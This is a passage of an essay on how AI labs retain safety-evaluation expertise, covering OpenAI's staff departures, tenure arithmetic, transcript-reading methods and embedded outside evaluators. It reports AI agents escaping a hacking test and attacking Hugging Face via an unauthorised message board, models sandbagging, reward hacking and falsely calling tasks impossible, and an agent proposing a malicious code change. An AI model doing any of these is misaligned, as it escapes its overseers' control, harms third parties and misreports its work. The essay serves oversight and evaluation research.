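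OpenAI still held back models after the July changes. In early August it slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities, and it later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which often ignored instructions. Some of the people who made or informed those decisions had presumably learned their jobs under the old structure, so the decisions are only modest evidence of how well the new structure will work in two years.

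### The Safety Advisory Group

When Candela left Preparedness, OpenAI told Obsolete that it had put all governance of this work under its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommended safeguards for models. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired the group. Its leaders served one-year terms, which a spokesperson said would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives".

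Rotating the chair keeps any one leader from becoming the only person who knows how the group reaches its decisions, and it gives several people practice at making the hardest ones. A new chair may also question an outdated test that the last chair had grown used to.

The disadvantage of a one-year term is that the chair has few cases to learn from. OpenAI published safety reports on 12 major launches in roughly three and a half years, or three to four a year. At that rate, a chair could hand over after about four major decisions and might not yet know whether any of them had been wrong. In a longer term, the chair could learn to recognise a weak argument from a product team or a test result that needs a second look, though catastrophes would still be too rare to learn from.

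The group can keep this knowledge if former chairs stay on as members or advisers. A lab could, for example, have each chair attend for six months before and after their year in the role, so that the current chair is always joined by the previous or next one. OpenAI's published framework of April 2025 described the group's role but did not name its members, so outsiders couldn't tell how much experience it had. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), the same month as Heidecke and Achiam.

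### What left with David Robinson

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which defines OpenAI's capability thresholds. His job made him an unusually important source of organisational memory, the person to ask why one model's report might describe a result as reassuring when a similar result had worried the company a year earlier.

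Some of what he knew is written down in the 12 reports, the framework and presumably many drafts. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the process continued without him. An outside reader can't tell whether the new card omitted a comparison he would have insisted on.

Robinson's reasons for leaving OpenAI complicate the case for keeping veterans, because they imply that the company needed expertise its experienced staff lacked. He mainly complained that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, trusting that it could fix problems as they arose. He thought frontier labs should run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson writes that as far as he knows, he never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

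Achiam, by then a former colleague, agreed that such practices weren't well enough established in AI safety, and added that methods that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough for current models. Mowshowitz also agrees but thinks that even a nuclear plant's safety culture would be inadequate for AI more intelligent than people. None of them measures how much a reactor engineer could contribute to evaluating a language model, and much of her knowledge would concern equipment that labs don't have. Her habits, such as treating a near miss as seriously as an accident, might transfer better.

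According to Mint, OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when it needed to. The reply answers part of Robinson's complaint about speed but doesn't cover whether the company will hire the people he thinks it lacks.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October the company said that three people, whom it did not name, had mishandled sensitive information by going outside its procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the matter involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

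The three researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports their account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

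Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note that OpenAI's research leaders wrote in response on 9 October. They said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was. They also said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgives mistakes made in good faith, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

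Outsiders have too little evidence to choose between these accounts. The researchers had criticised AI companies openly on social media for weeks. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. That supports the company's claim that it tolerated criticism, but he lost his job within three weeks. Both sides could be partly right, since someone may break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an investigator. To judge the case, an independent person would need to see what the three shared and the rules in force at the time.

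OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in 2024, when it dismissed researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had spent time on it. Silicon UK could not establish what they were supposed to have leaked.

Whatever happened in October, the remaining staff have to guess what they may tell outsiders. An evaluator who notices a fault in a test may want to ask METR whether it has seen the same thing. If she isn't sure which details she may share, she will probably ask a lawyer or say nothing. The researchers warned in their letter that the company's messages about the case had already discouraged open disagreement, although they had obvious reasons to think so. Clear rules matter more now that OpenAI has begun letting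 METR and three other outside organisations assess its models from inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Most of this record is about OpenAI, partly because journalists follow it closely and its former staff often publish their reasons for leaving. OpenAI's share of the record doesn't prove that other labs are better at keeping their experts.

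Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted by Scripps News, he wrote "The world is in peril" and suggested that he had found it hard to make the organisation's values govern its actions. In September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about the race to build more powerful models. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with considerable effort to maintain a safety culture, which he says shows in conversations with technical staff. But he has also met people there who assume they will manage somehow because they run things better than their rivals. These are one outsider's impressions, and he gives no figures on who stays.

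Less is public about Google DeepMind, and almost nothing about xAI. DeepMind's statement that people contribute to safety "across the company" suggests that it distributes at least some of the work, but doesn't show who decides whether to release a dangerous model. A lab that is rarely in the news might have a stable team of experts, or so few experts that nobody notices when they leave.

Departures from one lab can also benefit another. Scandinaro came to OpenAI from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. John Schulman, who led alignment at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to Thinking Machines in February 2025. People who move can bring a sense of which tests tend to break, though not confidential records. The field as a whole may therefore lose expertise more slowly than any one lab does. This helps a lab only if it can hire such people, and it doesn't help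 anyone who needs to know why their former lab rejected a particular test.

### How growth lowers average experience

Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-tenured employees. Fast hiring alone can produce this, so it does not necessarily mean that people keep leaving.

If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, then at any time half its employees have been there for less than a year, a quarter for one to two years, and an eighth for two to three. Only about 9 per cent (0.5³·⁵) have been there for more than three and a half years.

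Average time at the company, or tenure, follows a simple rule. If staff numbers grow at a steady continuous rate g, and people leave at a rate d that doesn't depend on how long they have worked there, average tenure eventually settles at 1/(g + d) years. Doubling every year means that g is about 0.69. The rule gives these averages:

| Growth in staff | Rate of leaving | Average tenure |
|---|---|---|
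| None | 20% a year | 5 years |
| Doubles every two years | None | 2.9 years |
| Doubles every year | None | 1.4 years |
| Doubles every year | 20% a year | 1.1 years |

A company that doubles its staff every year and keeps everyone has much less experience per person than a company of constant size that loses a fifth of its staff each year. A lab that tracks only its resignation rate would miss this.

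OpenAI's own plans were on this scale. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company intended to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* relays. Suppose the original staff had been there for an average of 18 months, and the company hired the other 3,500 evenly over nine months without losing anyone. The original staff would then average 27 months and the newcomers four and a half, for an overall average of about 17 months. Everyone has become more experienced, but average experience has fallen slightly. (The 18 and nine months are invented.)

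These numbers are company-wide, and most of the planned hires were in product development, engineering, research and sales. If a safety team of 100 stayed the same size, its experience would not fall, but the number of other employees per member would rise from 44 to 79. The team would have far more work to check, and more of its colleagues would be new and not know when to ask for its help.

Diluting a team's experience by hiring newcomers is less serious than losing experienced people, because the veterans are still there to explain, for example, why the lab rejected a test two years ago. Some newcomers also know more than their tenure suggests, since a person hired from METR may have tested more models than anyone on the team. And models change so quickly that the fourth year in the job may add less to a person's expertise than the first. The main problem is training. If a team of six,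 two of them experienced, grows to 20 by hiring beginners, each expert goes from having two colleagues to teach to having nine. The experts then have to teach each beginner less or do less evaluation themselves.

### Have tools replaced evaluators?

There is no public evidence that a frontier lab has cut its model evaluators because automated tools had replaced them. The closest case is Meta's dismissal of risk reviewers, who assessed products rather than models. OpenAI reportedly made the Preparedness changes to streamline before going public and to focus on its main business. There is no mention in these accounts of an automated judge having taken over the work.

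Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, cut its red team in 2025, but the reasons are disputed. Even if automation was one of them, the cuts would not show that a frontier lab had replaced its own evaluators, because Scale is a contractor. They would still matter to labs that buy some of their red teaming from outside, because a supplier's loss of experts would not appear in the labs' own staff numbers.

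The experts who resigned publicly gave other reasons. Jan Leike, who had helped lead Superalignment, said in 2024 that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, cited limits on what he could publish. The researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Robinson blamed the culture. OpenAI has disputed that it neglects safety, and told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its record and welcomed rigorous debate about risk.

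These resignations don't support the claim that automation pushes experts out, but they can do the same damage to a lab's knowledge, leaving an evaluator's successor with the same unanswered questions. The remedies differ, because teaching juniors to read transcripts would not keep someone who has lost faith in the company's leaders, and better leaders would not preserve the skill of someone who no longer reads transcripts.

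The lack of known cases is some evidence that labs have not made large cuts of this kind. Many former employees spoke publicly in 2026, and people replaced by a model would have had a newsworthy story. But a team can also shrink because vacancies go unfilled, or stay the same size and have five times as many models to test. Glass.ai's method would be too crude to detect either. A lab could show that neither is happening by publishing how many people evaluate its models, how many left during the year, and how many evaluations each evaluator had to sign off.

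## Methods for keeping expert judgement

Suppose the water-plant evaluator tells her manager that she will leave in three months. A better offer might not keep her, so he also wants the lab to retain as much of her knowledge as possible. He can get some of it written down, arrange for colleagues to learn more of it from her, and give them regular practice after she leaves. Most of these methods come from other industries. Since 2025, government institutes and labs have documented a few of them for AI evaluation, mainly those that involve reading transcripts.

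Three months is too short to record everything, so the lab manager has to choose. He could use the truck-factor method to find which tests only she can repair, but not to find the engineer who stops a run on her word. Delta Air Lines looked for both kinds of dependence, according to *Strategies for Preventing a Knowledge-Loss Crisis* in MIT Sloan Management Review. An earlier loss of experienced staff had led to delays, cancellations and higher costs. When 11,000 employees were leaving after the attacks of September 2001, Delta tried to keep people in jobs with few backups, people whom others turned to in a crisis, and people with many working relationships. The lab manager could find the people his engineers turn to by asking each engineer whom they last consulted about a strange result. The second part of Galan's review describes similar surveys and more complex analyses of who asks whom.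 It also reports that organisations often had no overall plan for keeping knowledge and improvised.

### Writing it down

A failure catalogue lists ways that tests and models have gone wrong. The evaluator's entry for the leftover password should record its effect on the score (12 false successes out of 30), how she confirmed it, and which script now checks for it. It should also record the first sign she noticed, which is easy to leave out. The script will catch the same mistake, but a newcomer needs the first sign to recognise a similar mistake that the script misses. In Collins's terms, a catalogue keeps relational knowledge, the kind that people could put into words but haven't.

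Evaluators have begun to publish lists of this sort. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for examining transcripts. Its contributors work at the UK AI Security Institute, METR, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several other organisations. The paper suggests reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. An experienced evaluator might have done this for years without telling anyone. The paper also describes a fault in AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. Error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later.

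There is some evidence that written aids help beginners. Ren and colleagues cite research in which prompt templates helped non-expert red teamers perform better.

An incident report describes a single event in the order people experienced it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described how an agent under test had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Staff then checked the full set of runs for similar incidents, using automated scanning and expert manual analysis. Newcomers can learn how to investigate by reading such a report, but not by reading a list of faults. Two pages would be enough for a near miss such as the leftover password.

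People and automated judges use a scoring guide to classify results. Dubois and colleagues recommend defining every category, giving examples that do and don't belong in it, and sometimes adding an "other" category for unforeseen cases. Borderline examples preserve the most judgement. In the water-plant test, a written plan counts as a partial success if a novice could follow it. Suppose one plan lists every command but omits a setting that differs from plant to plant. The evaluator rules that it doesn't count, because a novice couldn't work out what was wrong from the error message. Her reason is more useful than her verdict because a colleague can apply it to the next incomplete plan or argue with it.

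She can also leave behind a set of transcripts with her verdicts, which the lab can use to calibrate an automated judge. The procedure, adapted from Dubois and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Run the judge on a large number of transcripts.
2. Pick some from every category, including ones the judge did not flag and ones it was unsure about.
3. Have experts label them without seeing the judge's answers. Anything subjective, such as harmfulness, needs several experts.
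4. Compare the two sets of labels, read the disagreements and correct the scoring guide.
5. Test the judge again on transcripts that played no part in the corrections.

Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in tests of models' hacking skill. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in too many different ways. They then had a model sort the transcripts into four categories, from earnest attempts to persistent refusals. A researcher labelled a quarter of the dataset by hand, and the model's labels were 99 per cent accurate, though the paper is inconsistent about which model it tested. When they reviewed the results, they noticed that some models had abandoned the task and claimed that it was impossible, which the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. They widened one of the categories to include this behaviour.

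An evaluator's labels stay useful after she leaves. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to validate the whole set-up again whenever they change the judging model, and a lab can use old labels for that. METR had begun using models to look for behaviour that could spoil its evaluations, but had no reliable labels to check them against. It therefore built *MALT* (2025), a dataset of manually reviewed transcripts that show reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), along with harmless runs for comparison. Such a dataset preserves experts' verdicts only on the kinds of cases they have already seen.

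### An interview about one odd result

In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, an interviewer asks an expert about one real incident. If the manager instead asked the evaluator to write down everything she knows, she would probably do no better than the weapon designer did with his textbook. The expert first tells the story without interruption. The interviewer repeats it back, draws up a timeline and marks the moments when the expert's view of the situation changed. For each of those moments, they establish what she noticed, what she had expected and what else she considered doing. Finally, the interviewer changes some details of the story and asks what she would have done.

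In the invented lab, a colleague interviews the evaluator about the leftover password. He asks why she opened the transcripts, and she says that 30 successes felt like too many. When he asks how many she had expected, she says about 15, because the previous model had managed ten and the new one was doing about 50% better on similar tests. He asks which transcript she opened first. She says it was the shortest success, but she has to think about why. A model that breaks in legitimately has to explore the network, which takes at least 40 steps, and this run took 11. She had never thought of this as a rule, but a newcomer could start using it right away.

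The interviewer then asks whether she would have opened any transcripts if the judge had reported 16 successes. She admits that she probably wouldn't have, because she expected about that many. The interview has therefore also uncovered a weakness in her method, which would have missed a fault that added only a few successes. The lab should read some of the short successful transcripts whatever the total is.

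Researchers used this method with the neonatal nurses, which is good evidence that it can work. But people can easily invent a sensible reason for a hunch afterwards, so a lab should test the cues it collects. This is easier in an AI lab than in a hospital, because software can find every short successful run from the past year and someone can check whether those runs contain more shortcuts than the long ones. No lab or government institute appears to have published interviews of this kind with its evaluators, so for AI evaluation the method is a proposal borrowed from other fields.

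An ordinary exit interview is less likely to work. The questions are usually general, the interview takes place in the employee's last week, and it is hard to ask follow-up questions after they leave. Galan reports that Peter Massingham doubted both exit interviews and video recordings because leavers may be unwilling to share what they know. Galan also reports that other studies had overlooked whether such tools were appropriate. A lab would do better to interview whoever had the strangest result each month. After two years it would have 24 cases, and it would depend much less on employees' goodwill in their final week.

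### Passing it on in person

Some of what the evaluator knows can't be captured in a document, such as what counts as manipulative in a particular setting, or whose test environments need extra checking. Colleagues can learn this by working with her. In paired reading, she and a junior evaluator read the same transcript separately and write down their verdicts before comparing them, because otherwise he will probably agree with whatever she says. They can pass quickly over the verdicts that match and spend their time on those that differ.

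With overlap, the successor starts before the expert leaves. In the first month he watches her work. In the second he makes the decisions and she checks them. In the third he works alone and she only answers questions. The third month is the easiest to cut but probably the most valuable, because it exposes gaps in his knowledge while she can still fill them. It also lets an engineer who trusts her find out whether he can trust her successor.

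Evaluators in a rotation spend part of each year on one another's tests. This raises the truck factor and gives each test a reader who hasn't grown used to its faults. In *Mitigating the Disruptive Consequences of Knowledge Loss in Organizational Settings*, Mariano recommends this kind of overlap so that several people hold each important piece of knowledge. But every move makes someone a beginner again for a while, so a lab should move one person at a time. Moving whole teams at once would be a reorganisation, and Ren and colleagues cite research in which reorganisations disrupted institutional memory and important relationships.

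The evidence for teaching in person is mixed. Galan reports that job shadowing, in which one employee follows another at work, reduced the harm from turnover. Job enlargement, which gives people a wider range of tasks, did not appear to. If the same is true in AI labs, assigning a departing evaluator's tests to a colleague won't help much unless the evaluator also shows the colleague how to run them.

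Galan also describes research by Haesli and Boxall, who suggest that relying on documents suits firms in stable markets with high staff turnover, while teaching in person, combined with efforts to keep staff, suits firms with low turnover and fast-changing technology. A frontier lab has fast-changing technology but may also lose people often, so neither approach fits well. Its documents will quickly go out of date, and the people who know what has changed may leave. It probably needs both approaches, with short documents that people revise often.

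### Keeping readers in practice

To keep the evaluators who stay in practice, the lab could give each of them a few random transcripts every week, including some that the automated judge had passed as normal. Evaluators would record their verdicts before seeing the judge's. Comparing the two would also help the lab find what the judge was missing.

Evaluators already recommend reading transcripts by hand to check tests. Dubois and colleagues make it a separate step and warn that researchers are often tempted to rush or skip it. The UK AI Security Institute, in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a short guide to the same procedure, tells users to inspect at least a few transcripts themselves. Anthropic describes a similar check for Bloom, its tool for generating tests of a chosen behaviour. Before a large run, researchers generate sample tests and check that they capture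 what was intended. CAISI, in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, calls for more work on shared practices and tools. None of these sources presents reading as a way for readers to practise their own judgement, so using it for that purpose is still a proposal.

Reading even a small sample of transcripts can reveal why a model failed an evaluation. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an October 2025 case study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. Staff read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noticed that some models were refusing to take part. They then counted and found that one model had not engaged with the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts. It had submitted apologies as answers, and it used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Without this discovery, the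 institute could have mistaken the model's refusals for a lack of ability.

Airports test whether baggage screeners are still paying attention by using software to insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. Real weapons are rare in luggage, so screeners otherwise get little practice at finding them and little feedback on what they miss. If a screener reports a false image, she sees a message that it was artificial, and if she misses it, she is notified of that too. The airport also gets a record of how often each screener succeeds. It is harder to find out whether the practice makes screeners better at finding real weapons, because there are so few.

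A lab could plant failures among its transcripts in the same way:

1. Take an old transcript with a confirmed failure, or edit a clean one so that, for example, the model finds a leftover password.
2. Have someone outside the reading team keep a list of the planted transcripts.
3. Mix three of them into each batch of 60.
4. Tell the reader straight after each verdict whether she has caught or missed one.
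5. Record each reader's catches, misses and false alarms by type of failure.
6. Remove the planted transcripts before anyone calculates the model's score.

After ten weeks, each reader would have seen 30 planted failures. If she had caught 15, the lab could estimate that she notices between a third and two-thirds of such failures. After a year it would have a much better estimate. But people can plant only failures they already know about, so a high score wouldn't prove that she would notice a new kind. Edited transcripts may also look slightly odd, and readers would then learn to spot the editing.

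Some cases in METR's dataset are artificial, because METR prompted models to produce the bad behaviour, but METR built the dataset to test automated monitors. No lab appears to have published a similar programme for its human readers.

### How many transcripts someone has to read

The amount of reading a lab needs depends on how rare a failure is and how often readers notice it. Let p be the share of transcripts that contain the failure, and let s be the probability that a reader notices it when it is there. Each random transcript then has a probability of ps of leading to a discovery, and the probability of finding nothing in n transcripts is (1 − ps)ⁿ. If we set this to 5 per cent and solve for n, we get the number of transcripts that gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case:

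n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ps)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the table rounds n up. The table's assumptions are that each transcript takes 20 minutes, each person can read 60 transcripts a week, and the lab needs an answer in two weeks.

| Share with the failure (p) | Chance of noticing it (s) | Transcripts (n) | Hours of reading | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 | 100 | 3 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | 199 | 5 |
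| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | 998 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,990 | 1,997 | 50 |

A handful of skilled readers is enough to catch a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of transcripts. If their skills decay and they become half as likely to notice it, the lab loses as much protection as if half of them had left, and has to read twice as many transcripts to make up for it.

Finding a failure that occurs in 0.1 per cent of transcripts by reading at random would take more skilled people than most labs could spare. Knowing where to look greatly reduces the reading. If the failure occurs only among the shortest 5 per cent of transcripts, its rate in that group is 2 per cent, and a perfect reader needs to read 149 transcripts instead of 2,995. The evaluator's remark about short runs would then save the lab almost 950 hours. The lab should still read some transcripts at random, because reading only the short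 ones would miss a failure that occurs only in long runs.

A lab can also use the formula to work out what it can conclude when a reader finds no failures. If a reader who catches every failure finds none in 299 random transcripts, the lab can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If she catches only half of the failures, the lab can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 2 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that its case study lacked a sampling procedure that would set this kind of statistical limit on how common a problem was.

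The calculation assumes that transcripts are independent, but ten attempts at the same task are often similar, so a lab learns less from 299 transcripts of a few tasks than from 299 transcripts of many. It also assumes that a reader misses failures at random. Suppose half the readers always notice a certain failure and the other half never do, because they don't recognise it as one. The average value of s is still 50 per cent, but if the lab gives all 598 transcripts to one reader, its chance of finding the failure is about 50 per cent instead of 95. A lab should therefore divide the reading among people with different backgrounds, even when one person has time to do it all.

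### What is known about effectiveness

Researchers have described methods for keeping knowledge far more often than they have tested them. Galan reports contradictory findings on whether computer-based tools work better than other ways of passing on knowledge, and lists the effectiveness of most methods as a question for future research. Evidence is also thin in AI evaluation, where Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what evaluators know about analysing transcripts comes from informal experiments and anecdotes.

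The most detailed study, *Measuring the impact of knowledge loss* (Massingham, 2018), followed a large Australian government department with an ageing workforce. It covers three years of the department's five-year project to limit the damage from staff departures. Of 150 people invited, mainly engineers and technical staff, 118 took part in annual surveys and regular workshops.

In this study, the capacity to manage risk fell while the capacity to learn improved. The psychological contract, meaning what employees and employer feel they owe each other, also improved. But the remaining staff's knowledge stayed about the same overall, so they did not make up for the knowledge lost when others left.

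Galan's review lists the improved capacity to learn as a possible benefit of losing staff. The programme is a more likely cause, since it aimed to improve that capacity. This is uncertain, though, because Massingham studied only one organisation and had no similar department without a programme for comparison. If the result holds elsewhere, a lab should start a programme before its experts leave, because one that begins afterwards may raise morale without recovering the lost knowledge.

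In *An evaluation of knowledge management tools*, Massingham (2014) assessed 16 tools tried in the same project. Tools for planning what knowledge the organisation would need scored highest, followed by tools for measuring what it had. Tools for creating new knowledge did poorly. The main obstacle was working out how to use the tools in everyday work. The scores give modest support to the manager's decision to start by choosing what to keep.

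There is advice on retaining knowledge through planned job cuts, but little measurement of whether it works. Schmitt, Borzillo and Probst (2012), in *Don't let Knowledge Walk Away*, propose making specific levels of an organisation responsible for retaining knowledge. In a lab, a team leader might be responsible for the failure catalogue and an executive for funding overlap. This is a sensible way to stop people assuming that someone else is doing the work, but the paper doesn't test its framework or propositions. *Do downsizing decisions affect organisational knowledge and performance?*, a survey of employees, recommends training and job redesign for organisations that make cuts.

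The table shows which methods AI organisations have documented and which are still proposals, as far as published accounts show.

| Method | What it keeps | Use in AI evaluation, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure catalogues and incident reports | Known faults and how people found them | Documented by Dubois and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Scoring guides and expert labels | Standards, and verdicts on past cases | Documented by Dubois and colleagues and METR |
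| Unaided reading | Skill at spotting faults | Documented as a check on tests; a proposal as practice for readers |
| Rotation | A second person who knows each job | Documented for the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; otherwise a proposal |
| Critical decision interviews | The cues behind a hunch | Proposal, from research on firefighters and nurses |
| Paired reading and overlap | Judgement in borderline cases, and trust | Proposal, from research on turnover |
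| Planted failures | Attention, and a record of each reader's skill | Proposal, from airport screening |

### What these methods cost

These methods mainly take up staff time. Suppose that each of ten evaluators spends two hours a week on unaided reading, one person spends half a day a week updating the catalogue and scoring guide, and two people spend a day a month between them on an interview. That comes to about 26 of the team's 400 working hours a week, or about 6.5 per cent. For each departure, three months of overlap also costs an extra three months' salary. A lab can manage this, but in the week before a launch it will be tempted to drop all of it, because nothing visible goes wrong when people skip a reading session. A manager could guard against this by refusing to sign off a result until someone has recorded which transcripts they read.

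Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A catalogue of attacks that worked would help an attacker, especially in biology, but if only three people can open it, the rest of the team can't learn from it. A lab could split each entry into a general lesson that everyone can read, such as that short successes deserve a second look, and details of the attack that only a few can see. Sharing with outsiders is harder still because, as Ren and colleagues note, organisations fear that disclosing what their red teams find will damage their reputations. The UK AI Security Institute avoided this problem in its case study by calling the two developers A and B. If labelled transcripts are published, future models may also train on them and learn what evaluators look for.

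Written rules also become outdated. A better model might break into the imitation plant in 11 steps without taking a shortcut, and the evaluator's rule would wrongly mark its success as suspicious. Another model might take a shortcut but add 30 pointless steps, and the rule would miss it. Mariano points out that organisations can lose the reason behind stored knowledge as well as its content, and that people stop using a store when they can't find things in it. Turning know-how into general statements can also remove the details that made it useful. Each entry therefore needs a date, the model it came from, the evaluator's reason and the name of someone who will review it.

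The reviewer should be willing to delete entries. Galan cites research showing that deliberately abandoning outdated knowledge helped Spanish hospitality firms recover from losing marketing expertise. But an old rule may also be protecting the lab from a problem nobody remembers. Before deleting the rule about short runs, the reviewer could read the last few dozen transcripts it flagged and see how many contain a real fault.

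## Independent evaluators and legal duties as a second store of expertise

A lab may drop its reading sessions, skip the overlap and let an experienced evaluator leave without interviewing her. Her kind of judgement could still survive outside the company if independent evaluators have similar skills and enough access to the lab's models to apply them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let such evaluators work inside their companies, after an incident that three outsiders had investigated in August.

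### Three people and the records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to examine what the agents had done and why. Two METR employees and a contractor did the work, and METR took no payment, according to CNBC (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at OpenAI's offices at first, and that two more visits brought the total to six days.

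METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. If the three investigators had read the board for eight hours a day on all six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each item.

They therefore gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. The agents made it possible to cover so much material, but the investigators still had to decide which findings to check. Beginners using the same agents would probably have believed more of the mistakes.

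The investigators could tell from the records which agent posted a message, but they had to infer why. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers. An investigator can support such a conclusion by comparing what agents wrote about their plans with what they did next. This is harder with hundreds of agents, because one may copy another's plan without sharing its aim. Greenblatt admitted that the field lacks good ways to understand what agents are trying to do when many of them work together. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, even an expert's judgment of the motive deserves limited trust, because few people have seen such an incident and later events are unlikely to show whether the judgment was right.

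The outsiders also had help from people who knew OpenAI's systems. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, TheZvi, the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed had been closely involved with the report. So the investigation is good evidence that skilled outsiders can work quickly alongside insiders, but it doesn't show that outsiders could manage alone.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws another lesson from the incident. Labs have often given outside testers only the final checkpoint, the version they are about to release. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a lab. The argument is still sound, because even the best evaluator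 can't find faults in a model without access to it.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the evaluators' own announcements, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and TheZvi.

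| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions and approves which employees it talks to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), including failures that existing tests may have missed | One training run, with a second study under discussion | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
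| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

The terms give the assessors some freedom in what they report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

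Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will be able to read models' unedited reasoning and many old transcripts. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

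Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody will see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people OpenAI has not approved. Mowshowitz, writing in TheZvi, welcomes the pilots but objects that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

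The limits on conversation could be the biggest obstacle to assessors learning what experienced staff know. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx says of interviews with employees. Suppose an engineer tells someone from Apollo that her team dropped a test two years ago because it kept failing harmless models. If OpenAI has not approved her as a contact, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing it with her in any depth. Apollo can't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is a sensible protection against gossip, but if the reason for dropping the test was never written down, Apollo may have no independent way to establish it.

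### What has come of Anthropic's commitment

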